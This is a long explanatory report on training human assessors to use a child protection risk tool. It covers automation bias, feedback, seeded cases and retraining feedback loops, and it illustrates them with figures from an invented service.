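Even after general training in AI, people have remained vulnerable to its mistakes. In an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

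Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each. The recommendations were optional, and NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted them.

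Because every physician in the trial had taken the course, the trial can't rule out that it helped somewhat. But to tell which of six confident answers is wrong, people need to know the subject or the particular tool's weaknesses, not just that language models make mistakes.

Professional experience can supply knowledge of the subject. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did, because the physicians could check an explanation against what they already knew. The physicians in the experiments on the invented drug averaged more than ten years in practice, but they had no relevant knowledge to check the labels against. A protection service should give new assessors the most practice, without assuming that experienced ones will notice every kind of error.

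#### Teaching where the tool fails

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach people the weaknesses of one AI system. Participants answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI, which was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. One group of 50 first worked through nine selected examples. After each, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related examples that showed the limits of its competence. They then wrote down a rule about when to trust it.

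Only 25 of the 50 taught participants identified the right topics. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as trusting the AI on "people" when it was good only on musicians, or rules unrelated to its errors. On a 100-point measure of how well answers matched the correct ones, the taught group averaged 58.2 and an untaught group averaged 57.6. The comparison favoured the untaught group, because only they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Participants with accurate rules often failed to follow them, but still scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the taught group. They may have scored higher because they were more careful people.

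If half the learners miss the lesson, the teacher should probably state it. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that automates this. The software finds groups of similar cases in which people's habits of using or ignoring the AI make them less accurate. A language model describes each group in plain words, and new users practise on examples from it.

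In a test with blurred photographs of roads, people looked for traffic lights with help from an AI system.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% |
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% |
| People with AI, after training and with advice in each case on whether to use it | 79.9% |

Training turned a slight loss from working with AI into a gain. Adding case-by-case advice brought no further benefit and made people slower. But the same kind of training had no effect on exam questions from various subjects, where accuracy was 75.0% without it and 74.4% with it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was already so much more accurate than the participants (72.9% compared with 52.8%) that there was less to teach, and that its explanations often showed when an answer was uncertain. The invented service looks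 more like the traffic-light test, because its assessors (84.2%) and its tool (88.2%) are similarly accurate and make different mistakes.

#### Practice in child protection screening

These exercises had known right answers, but the right answer for a child protection referral may not be known for years. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) therefore aimed to teach "critical use", which means weighing a prediction against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks, rather than accuracy. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with AI predictions, quickly and with nothing at stake. Their disagreements with the AI came to resemble those of experienced workers, and their explanations drew on the written accounts of each case, which the model did not use.

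This is the closest match to the invented service's work, but learning to judge cases as experienced workers do helps only if those workers are right. If experienced staff overlook neglect in tidy homes, novices can learn to overlook it too. The service should use this kind of practice to teach new assessors what the tool leaves out, then check their decisions against reviewed cases.

### Feedback on confidence

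An assessor's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they follow the tool. Ma and colleagues had people predict whether a person's income exceeded a certain level and say how sure they were. They first tested, without any AI, three ways of improving calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) in 241 people. Participants who had to explain why their answer might be wrong became better calibrated but found the task more demanding. Betting coins on each answer did not reliably improve calibration. Feedback improved it without making the task less pleasant. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low, and they later saw a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy. People who received no help were worse calibrated than those who received feedback, but more satisfied with their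 calibration.

In a further experiment, 117 people made the same predictions with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Those who had received confidence feedback rejected correct advice less often and made more accurate final decisions, but they followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else. When they disagreed with the AI, they tended to go with whichever answer was held more confidently, which led to more errors when the AI was confident but wrong.

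Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the feedback group worked through 20 extra cases with answers. The result is also of limited use to the invented service, whose assessors mainly need to stop abandoning correct answers.

Confidence feedback can do harm if it goes to the wrong people. In 2023, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju reported that people who overrated their own performance relied too little on AI advice. A tutorial corrected their self-assessment and improved their reliance, but it risked worsening reliance among people who had underrated themselves. Ma and colleagues add that the tutorial addressed people's overall ability at the task, while the decision to accept advice depends on the individual case.

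In the invented audit, assessors' first judgements are right in 84.2% of all cases but in only 40% of the cases where the tool disagrees with them. Feedback on assessors' confidence in themselves should therefore cover disagreements separately, as should figures on the tool's accuracy.

### Seeded cases and the airport example

Airport screeners almost never see a real threat, so many airports train them with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Within seconds of the screener's decision, a message either confirms that the reported threat was a test or shows what the screener missed. Managers also get a record of how many of these threats screeners catch.

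People miss some threats because real threats are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when targets were rare, people could still distinguish pictures with a target from those without, but became too ready to answer "nothing there". Short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay careful through later periods with rare targets and no feedback.

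In the invented service, one unflagged report in 35 contains a missed harm, so its assessors may develop the same habit. If each assessor received 20 seeded reports a year, ten with a missed harm and ten harmless, about one unflagged report in 20 would contain a harm.

If practice mainly makes assessors more willing to raise an alarm, it will also produce more false alarms. Suppose seeded cases raised the catch rate for missed harms from 27% to 40%, but also raised the rate of wrong overrides on harmless unflagged reports from 3.4% to 5%. Assessors would find about 31 more harms a year and order about 132 more needless visits, or roughly four for each extra harm found. The service would gain if it considers a missed harm as bad as nine false alarms, but it has to measure both effects to know whether practice helps overall.

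The laboratory findings may not fully apply to risk assessment. A screener can recognise a gun's shape in seconds, but neglect may become apparent only from several unremarkable facts taken together. The screener's task also ends with the image, whereas an assessor might phone the school named in a seeded file. The service could prevent this by revealing the test as soon as the assessor enters a decision or tries to contact anyone, but the test would then measure only how well assessors read files.

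#### Artificial cases, gaming and resentment

A seeded case can teach the wrong skill if people can tell it from a real one. Screeners who see the same pictures repeatedly may memorise them, and assessors may notice that seeded reports contain no spelling mistakes. The service should build seeded cases from old reports with known outcomes, changing the identifying details but keeping the spelling mistakes and other untidy parts. It should retire each case after every assessor has read it once.

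Assessors who know that seeded cases exist may look for signs of a test or warn one another. This does less damage when they have little to gain from it, because seeded cases look like ordinary ones and the results do not affect pay. Gaming is also a reason to include seeded cases in which the tool is right, since otherwise anyone who recognises a seeded case knows to override the tool.

Resentment is harder to prevent. Assessors may see seeded cases as traps, especially if they have to leave an urgent family waiting while they work on an invented one. The service should tell them in advance how many seeded cases it uses and why, and send none on days with a backlog. It should also let assessors challenge answers they think are wrong. Some challenges will be justified, since even experienced reviewers disagree about old files.

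#### How little one person's results show

One assessor's results on seeded cases are noisy, as they are in the audit. If an assessor catches 8 of 30 seeded tool errors (27%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 44%, so a colleague who catches 12 of 30 may be no better at spotting them.

Pooling the assessors' results gives a more precise estimate. If together they caught 80 of 300 seeded errors, the confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 22% to 32%, assuming the results are independent, which is precise enough to show that the team misses most errors. The service should use pooled results to decide what to teach and whether the teaching works. Individual assessors should see their own results case by case, to learn from them, and supervisors should not use those results in appraisals.

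### When people stop trusting the tool

Feedback that shows assessors the tool's mistakes may lead them to ignore the tool. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the model's. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which assessors can already do if they are able to override the tool.

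Seeded cases increase the risk because they have to contain errors more often than ordinary cases do. At the invented tool's usual error rate, an assessor would have to read about 127 seeded cases to see 15 errors. If half of 30 seeded cases contain errors, the tool appears to be wrong half of the time. Each result should therefore come with a reminder that the service chose these cases for their difficulty and that the tool is wrong in about 12 of 100 ordinary cases.

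Assessors also need to see their own mistakes next to the tool's. At the audit's rates, one assessor disagrees with the tool about 100 times a year:

| Disagreements in one assessor's year (invented service) | Kept first judgement | Followed the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor right, tool wrong | 16 | 24 |
| Assessor wrong, tool right | 15 | 45 |

Someone who heard only about the 24 correct answers they gave up might decide to ignore the tool. They would then keep those 24 but lose the 45 that the tool put right. Showing people all four numbers lets them see what they lose through each mistake. This may not be enough, because people in the 2015 experiments turned away from a model even after seeing it outperform a person.

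A specific rule for when to follow the tool is more useful to assessors than general advice to trust it more or less. If the audit's pattern for families without earlier records holds for new cases, an assessor who kept their own judgement for those families and followed the tool for the rest would be right in 80 of the 100 disagreements instead of 61.

### A feedback schedule for the invented service

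The service could combine practice, seeded cases and reviews of real decisions. Immediate answers let an assessor connect a mistake with its cause, and periodic summaries stop the latest memorable case from having too much influence. Ma and colleagues used both for these reasons.

| When (invented service) | What assessors do | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| First month | Practise on 20 old cases, with the answer after each and a stated rule about where the tool fails | 67, first year only |
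| Spread over the year | Receive 30 seeded cases, 15 of them with tool errors, and see the answer after each decision | 100 |
| Every month | Get a colleague's verdict on one real disagreement with the tool, within two weeks | 80 |
| Every quarter | Discuss pooled results and two or three difficult cases for an hour | 80 |
| Every year | Go through their own four numbers with a supervisor for half an hour | 20 |

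The 15 seeded errors would consist of ten missed harms and five false alarms. The other 15 cases would be ten harmless unflagged reports and five correct flags, so assessors couldn't infer the answer from whether a report was flagged. The colleague who reviews a real disagreement should choose it at random, because assessors might pick cases they were proud of and supervisors might pick cases that had gone badly wrong.

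A disagreement between an assessor and the tool sometimes reveals a fault that training can't fix, such as police calls that belong to a previous tenant. The service should report these faults to whoever maintains the tool instead of teaching 20 people to work around them.

After the first year, the schedule takes about 280 hours annually, not counting the preparation of seeded cases, or about a sixth of the time assessors spend reading reports. They currently spend 1,417 hours on unflagged reports and find about 65 missed harms, or one every 22 hours. To match that rate, feedback would have to help them find about 13 more, raising the catch rate for missed harms from 27% to about 32%. No experiment has shown that feedback achieves this with experienced caseworkers. The service could give feedback to ten randomly chosen assessors first and add the other ten six months later, comparing the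 two groups' pooled catch rates and needless visits in the meantime. Both groups would need to receive the seeded cases from the start, but only the first would see the answers during those six months.

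## Using assessors' decisions to improve the tool

Services can use overrides to learn about the tool as well as the assessor, and developers can retrain the model on assessors' decisions. This retraining can make the tool worse. Assessors see the score before they decide, so the model is partly learning from its own earlier output.

### How a decision becomes a label

A model learns from labels, the answers attached to past cases. In the simplest feedback loop, the tool scores a report, the assessor accepts or overrides the result, and the software stores the final decision as the correct label. Every few months the developer retrains the model on these labels and uses the new version to score later reports.

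In the hypothetical protection service's audit of 1,000 cases, the tool made 118 errors, and assessors' final decisions repeated 86 of them. If the service uses those decisions as labels, it records those 86 errors (73%) as correct results and corrects only the other 32. It also records 30 of the tool's correct results as errors, because assessors wrongly overrode them.

Retraining on the overrides alone would not help much either, since only 32 of the 62 were right. Overrides by most bail judges would also make poor labels, given what Angelova and colleagues found about their accuracy.

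More rounds of retraining would not fix the problem. Suppose that each new version reproduces its labels exactly, and that assessors keep catching 27% of errors and wrongly overriding 3.4% of right results. If one version makes e errors in 1,000 cases, the next makes:

next errors = 0.73 × e + 0.034 × (1,000 − e)

The invented tool's errors would fall from 118 to 116 after one round and eventually settle just above 110. If assessors came to trust the tool more and caught only 15% of its errors, the first round would raise the total to 130 and later rounds would raise it to about 185.

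A real model would not copy its labels so exactly. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges appear to treat noise as informative. A model trained on many judges' decisions may average out some of these reactions, but it will keep any mistaken habit that most of the judges share.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Training the tool on real outcomes avoids copying assessors' decisions, but a service sees outcomes only for some cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this problem in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions therefore hide some of the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. Child protection has the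 same difficulty, because a service has findings only for the cases someone decided to investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring and credit.

In the invented service, assessors also miss about 175 of the 240 harms that the tool misses each year. If a third of those come to light within the year, about 117 remain hidden, and a careless developer would label those cases safe. The next version of the tool would give lower scores to similar families, and assessors would have even less reason to look at them.

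Statisticians often correct for missing outcomes by weighting. If one in 20 reports of a certain type leads to a visit, an analyst can count each visited family 20 times. This works only if every type of report has some chance of a visit, a condition called positivity. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. Experts may be so sure about some cases that they always make the same decision, and if that decision is not to visit, the analyst has no outcomes to weight.

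Unrecorded information causes a separate problem. An assessor may visit one family and not another because of a caller's tone of voice, so the visited families differ from the rest in ways the data do not show. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), an analyst can then only partly determine what an algorithm could achieve. A precise answer requires assuming that recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome recorded.

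*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which uses differences in how strict decision-makers are. An analyst takes the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, then removes those the model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The remaining group's failure rate shows how the model would have performed at that judge's level of strictness. The comparison is fair only if both judges receive similar cases. A protection service could adapt the method by starting with the assessor who orders the most visits, if the software allocates reports at random.

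Contraction helps to evaluate a tool, but it does not show what happened to families whom nobody visited. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluation data come from the same decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. Better statistical methods can extract more from those data, but a service has to collect new evidence to learn about its closed cases.

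### How a small difference can run away

A tool used to choose where people look can also create the evidence for its next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime was in. Every day, an officer draws a ball and patrols the area it represents. If the officer discovers a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour.

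Let n(A) and n(B) be the numbers of balls, and λ(A) and λ(B) the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The probability that the next new ball belongs to B is:

n(B) × λ(B) / (n(A) × λ(A) + n(B) × λ(B))

Suppose the chances are 10% in A and 11% in B. With equal numbers of balls, B receives 52.4% of new records, which is its fair share. But once B has 60% of the balls, it receives 62.3% of new records, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues show that in the long run every patrol goes to B. If both areas have the same crime rate, the final split depends on chance and on the records the system started with.

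They also simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it sent all patrols there. Adding reports from residents reduced the error, because these reports do not depend on where officers patrol, but it did not eliminate the error. When both sources have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols.

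The repair discards more records from places that officers visit more often. If 60% of patrols go to B, the analyst keeps 40% of the crimes discovered there and 60% of those discovered in A. B's share of new records then returns to 52.4%. This filter changes only the data that enter the model, so an agency could use it with a tool it can't modify. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial policing system, the filter moved predictions towards the correct ratio, though they remained noisy. The proof assumes that discovered and reported crimes both match the true rates, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are often skewed.

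A protection service has some defence against this loop, because teachers, neighbours and doctors report families regardless of their scores. But each visit leaves a record, and if the tool counts past involvement as a risk factor, an unnecessary visit this year can raise the family's score next year. The developer should mark visits that followed a flag and check how much they contribute to later scores.

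### When acting on a score changes the outcome

Successful visits can bias the model as well as mislead auditors and assessors. If visits prevent half of the harm in flagged households, a model retrained on the outcomes would estimate their risk at about half of what it would be without a visit.

Retraining the tool on outcomes that visits have changed could make it unstable. Suppose families of a certain type have a 16% risk if nobody visits, and the service flags reports with a risk of 10% or more. Visits reduce the observed risk to 8%, so the retrained model stops flagging these families. Without visits, their risk returns to 16%, and the next version flags them again, but only after some of them have come to harm.

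Researchers have found this kind of degradation in simulations of hospital models. In 2020 George Adam and colleagues showed how a model's errors could enter later medical records, and so its training data, if clinicians trusted its predictions. In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated models that predict death or kidney injury and found that the models could lose accuracy when retrained after clinicians had acted on their predictions. Hospitals could therefore mistake the effects of good treatment for faults in the original model.

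To avoid this, the service needs to record who received a visit and what help followed, and train the model to estimate what a family's risk would be without that help. That estimate again depends on comparable families who were not visited. For types of family that always receive a visit, keeping the original estimate may be safer than updating it.

### Bias that passes between people and AI

The effect also works by changing assessors' own judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a small bias from people to an AI system and back to other people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. The correct answer was "more sad" for half of the groups, but participants chose it 53% of the time. An image classifier trained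 on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

New participants then judged each group, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. At first they showed almost no bias, but by the last block of trials they chose "more sad" 61% of the time, counting only the judgements they made before seeing the classifier's answer to the same group. When participants saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's, their bias did not grow.

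The classifier exaggerated the bias because its labels were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched towards sadness, it reproduced a bias of three percentage points. When the labels were random apart from the same small bias, it classified every group as sad, because that bias was the only pattern that could improve its predictions. Risk assessment also produces inconsistent labels, so a slight tendency shared by assessors to distrust young parents, for example, could become a strong one in the retrained tool.

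An accurate system can improve people's own judgement in the same way. In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in participants' own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. But participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although the measured influence was about equal. An audit therefore can't rely on assessors to notice that their judgement is drifting.

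These were brief perceptual tasks, and an assessor who can phone a school may resist the tool's influence better than someone judging faces in half a second. The experiment still weakens the case for treating first judgements as independent of the tool. Assessors make them before seeing the score for the current case, but may have learned the tool's tendencies from thousands of earlier cases.

### Collecting better labels

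The invented service should store the first judgement, the score, the final decision and any known outcome in separate fields. In the audit, first judgements repeat 38 of the tool's 118 errors, while final decisions repeat 86. First judgements are wrong in 158 of 1,000 cases, so they are poor labels on their own. They are more useful for finding cases to investigate, because the 200 cases where they disagree with the tool include 80 of its 118 errors.

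Reason codes show which overrides say anything about risk. If a supervisor cancels a visit because another agency is already helping, the family may still be in danger, and the cancellation should not teach the model that it is safe. The service's 620 overrides a year might divide as follows:

| Reason for the override (invented service) | Number | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A record was wrong or belonged to someone else | 90 | Correct the record and recalculate the score |
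| The assessor knew something the tool did not use | 250 | Send a sample to blind review and consider a new input |
| Another agency was already helping | 80 | Leave the risk label unchanged |
| The assessor read the same facts differently | 200 | Send a sample to blind review |

Busy assessors may pick the first code on the list, so someone has to compare a sample of codes with the files.

In blind review, a colleague labels the case without seeing the score or the earlier decision. This keeps the tool from influencing the label, but the reviewer must also be accurate. If reviewers were right 84.2% of the time, as assessors were in their first judgements, their labels would contain more errors than the tool's results. A majority of three such reviewers would be right at most 93.3% of the time, and less often if they tended to make the same mistakes. The service could get more accurate labels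 by using experienced reviewers and giving them more time and any outcomes that have since become known.

The service also has to review cases where the first judgement agreed with the tool, because these contain 38 of the 118 errors in the audit. Suppose it records first judgements for all 10,000 reports and randomly selects 150 of the 2,000 disagreements and 150 of the 8,000 agreements, whatever their scores. If reviewers recognised every error, they would find about 60 tool errors among the disagreements and seven among the agreements. Simply combining the two samples would give an error rate of 22%, when the tool's actual rate is 11.8%. To correct this, the analyst has to count each reviewed disagreement about 13 times and each reviewed agreement about 53 times, so the software must record every case's chance of selection.

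If each review takes 20 minutes and a third reviewer joins only when the first two disagree, reviewing 300 cases would take about 230 hours. A sample of 300 is too small to train a new model, but large enough to reveal some large errors in the existing labels. If the law allows it, staff could also check school or hospital records for part of the sample, so that even the lowest-scored reports would have some chance of a known outcome.

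To find out whether first judgements are drifting towards the tool, the service could have assessors decide a random group of reports without ever seeing a score. The Colorado trial used such a group. In the invented service, withholding the score from 500 reports would lead to about 21 more wrong decisions, at the audit's rates. Withholding scores is easier to justify before a trial has shown that the tool helps. The service should let staff reveal the score in an emergency. If it only needs to measure drift, it could use old cases instead.

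*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a factory operator who, with a spare ready, ignores a warning about a failing pump to find out whether the prediction is right. A child protection service can't test a prediction this way, because it would have to leave a family it believes to be in danger unvisited.

### Learning from consistent experts

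Experts' decisions can contain information that outcomes miss. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed a way to use decisions only where experts appear to agree, even though just one expert has assessed each case:

1. Train a model to predict experts' decisions from the recorded facts.
2. Select cases where it predicts one decision with at least 95% probability.
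3. Check how much each prediction would change if one expert's past cases counted for slightly more, and drop cases where it depends on one or a few people.
4. Use the experts' decisions as labels for the remaining selected cases, and observed outcomes for all other cases.
5. Train the risk model on these combined labels.

This addresses the failure of positivity. If experts always close a certain type of report, there are no investigation outcomes for that type, but the experts' agreement may itself be informative.

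De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the method on 46,544 child protection calls in Allegheny County. A model trained only to predict removal to foster care was poor at identifying families whom investigators later offered services. The combined labels improved precision for those families and for cases in which investigators confirmed the allegations, while keeping most of the accuracy in predicting foster care. The test could measure precision only among calls that workers had chosen to investigate, so selective labels still affected it.

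The method fails if all experts share a firm prejudice. In a simulation of hospital triage, training on outcomes alone gave an AUC of about 0.80. Training on combined labels raised it to about 0.86 when experts made various mistakes but were reliable about some patients. When every simulated expert turned away all women, the AUC with combined labels fell to 0.60. A large change in how often the model selects each group can be a warning, but nobody can tell from the decisions alone whether experts agree because they are right.

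The Allegheny calls date from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its tool. In a service that already uses a tool, assessors may make consistent decisions because they all see the same score. The invented service could then mistake shared overreliance for expertise, so it should apply the method to decisions from before the tool, or to first judgements after checking them for drift.

### Checking an update against a frozen test set

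Contaminated labels also distort the test of a new model. The invented tool appears to be right in 93.8% of audited cases when it is measured against assessors' final decisions, but it is actually right in 88.2%. A new version that copied those decisions perfectly would score 100% on the same test, an apparent gain of 6.2 percentage points, while its real accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, to 88.4%.

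Before each update, the developer should run the old and new versions on a frozen test set, a fixed collection of cases that have independently checked answers and have never been used for training. The results should show missed harms and false alarms separately, both overall and for groups such as families with no earlier records. Someone other than the developer should hold the answers, because developers who repeatedly adjust a model to improve its test result will eventually fit it to those cases. As the population changes, the service should add a new test set and keep the old one for comparison.

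Automatic retraining would bypass this check. Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which temporarily changes how a system handles a case or situation, from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. By this distinction, an assessor's override should affect only the family being assessed, and the model should stay the same until experts approve an update. Many similar overrides are a good reason to consider an update.

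### Correcting the score or questioning the target

Sometimes the labels are accurate, but the tool is predicting the wrong thing. Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, used the term "single-loop learning" for correcting errors without questioning goals or rules. His example was a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room gets too cold. Double-loop learning also involves asking whether the temperature setting is right.

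Suppose the invented service had trained its tool to predict re-referral, meaning another report about the same family within a year. Two districts each have 1,000 families, and 80 families in each come to harm. Schools in the northern district report concerns readily, so the service receives new reports about 200 families there, compared with 60 in the southern district. A perfectly calibrated tool whose only input was the district would score northern families at 20% and southern families at 6%, although their risk of harm is 8% in both places. With a threshold of 10%, it would flag every northern family and no southern ones.

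In single-loop learning, the service would add more records or retrain the tool more often. The tool would then predict re-referral better, but its scores would not be a better guide to harm. In double-loop learning, the service would ask whether re-referral is the right target. It might compare the scores with hospital records, as Grimon and Mills did in Colorado, and find that the scores reflect which schools make reports.

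Allegheny's choice of target was more defensible. The county chose removal to foster care because it is serious and less subject to individual workers' habits than other outcomes. But some families need help even though their children don't need to be removed. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that if workers adopted the tool's target, the agency might investigate mainly cases that end in removal and overlook children whom earlier support could protect.

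Overrides can prompt this kind of question if managers read the reasons behind them. If assessors often write "low chance of removal, but needs support", the target may be too narrow. If they keep cancelling visits because no staff are available, the problem may be the threshold or the budget. Herrmann recommends that people who frequently intervene help decide what to change. A protection service should also consult families, because assessors may never hear from people who did not seek help for fear of an investigation.

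Changing the outcome the tool predicts is a larger step than retraining it. A 12% score for re-referral warrants a different decision from a 12% score for serious harm, so the service would have to set a new threshold, rewrite its review rule and repeat the audit.

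## Testing before release and changing the level in use

A fixed test set measures a model's accuracy, but not how assessors will use its scores. A service therefore has to test the tool and its assessors together, first where mistakes harm nobody and then on a limited number of real cases. Caseloads, staff and families keep changing after release, so the service also needs rules for raising or lowering the level of human intervention.

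### Four stages of testing

Testing starts with the frozen set of past cases, which can rule out a bad tool within days. But this year's reports may differ from the old ones.

The next stage is silent running, in which the software scores every new report while assessors work as usual without seeing the scores. This exposes practical faults, such as police records that arrive after the assessor has already decided. It can also reveal drift, as it did at the NHS sites that tested Google's mammography system. It also records how assessors decide without the tool, a baseline that the service can't easily recover after launch. Silent running doesn't show whether assessors would follow the scores.

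The service can answer that question with a simulation. Assessors work through realistic files with the score on the screen, and the service plants tool errors among them. Because the service knows the right answers, it can measure the catch rate, wrong overrides and the time spent on each file. It can also make the tool fail badly on purpose, which would be unacceptable with real families. The main weakness is that assessors know their mistakes won't harm anyone, so they may read more or less carefully than they would on a busy working day.

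The last stage is limited live use, in which a computer randomly selects which reports show a score, as in the Colorado trial. Only this stage can show whether the tool changes what happens to families, but it can miss rare harms and effects that take years to appear, such as loss of skill.

Before each stage, the service should write down what counts as a pass and what would stop the live trial early. After a major update, it should repeat at least the simulation and the tests on past cases.

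### People alone, the tool alone, and both

A test that compares assessors with and without the tool shows whether the tool helps them. The test must also include the tool's results alone to show whether the assessors improve on those results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive figure means that people working with AI did better than the comparison, either people alone or AI alone.

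| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
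| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the stronger of the two alone. The last two rows suggest that the result may depend on how good people are at the task. In one set of experiments with the same design, people judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

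Results varied widely around these averages, and people made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, so the analysis provides little evidence about review rules that divide cases between people and AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system by the same researchers that updates the analysis automatically and covers only generative AI. Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. They scored 0.35 lower than the better of people alone or AI alone, but only 171 effect sizes allowed that comparison. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, although this finding was exploratory. The new figures support the older ones, but they warrant less confidence than their sample size suggests because AI agents selected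 the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

### What a gain of 0.2 percentage points is worth

In the hypothetical protection service, the tool is more accurate than the assessors, which is the situation where adding people usually made results worse. Its assessors do slightly better than that. If the audit's rates apply equally to flagged and unflagged reports, a year's 10,000 decisions would contain these errors:

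| Who decides (invented service) | Missed harms | Needless visits | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 153 | 1,427 | 1,580 | 84.2% |
| Tool alone | 240 | 940 | 1,180 | 88.2% |
| Assessors with the tool | 194 | 966 | 1,160 | 88.4% |

The tool clearly improves the assessors' accuracy. It is much less certain that the assessors are more accurate than the tool, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.3 percentage points worse to 1.7 better. Confirming a true gain of 0.2 points would take about 120,000 cases, or 12 years of reports.

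In 1,667 hours of reading, the assessors prevent 46 missed harms but add 26 needless visits. This is a good trade-off for a service that considers a missed harm as bad as nine false alarms. At that ratio, assessors with the tool do best, followed by assessors alone. At the 50 to 1 ratio from the service's review costs, assessors alone do best because they miss the fewest harms.

All of this depends on which errors the assessors catch. In the less favourable version of the audit, they correct only 8% of missed harms and cancel enough correct flags to leave about as many people in danger as the tool would alone. The service should use the simulation to find out which errors its assessors catch before it justifies human review by claiming that they would prevent 46 harms.

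A service has reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. Someone has to explain the decision to the family and listen if they say a record is wrong. The law may require a person to decide, and the service needs staff who can carry on if the tool fails. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing people with and without AI is useful where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

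These reasons justify a review only if the assessor acts on them. The service could test this by asking assessors to use the file to justify a random sample of decisions without mentioning the score, and by counting how often new information from a family changes the result.

### Measuring the effect when outcomes are hidden

Random assignment partly solves the problem of selective labels, as Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

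In the invented service, suppose a computer hides the score for 1,000 reports and shows it for another 1,000. At the audit's rates, the results would be:

| Result (invented trial) | Score hidden | Score shown |
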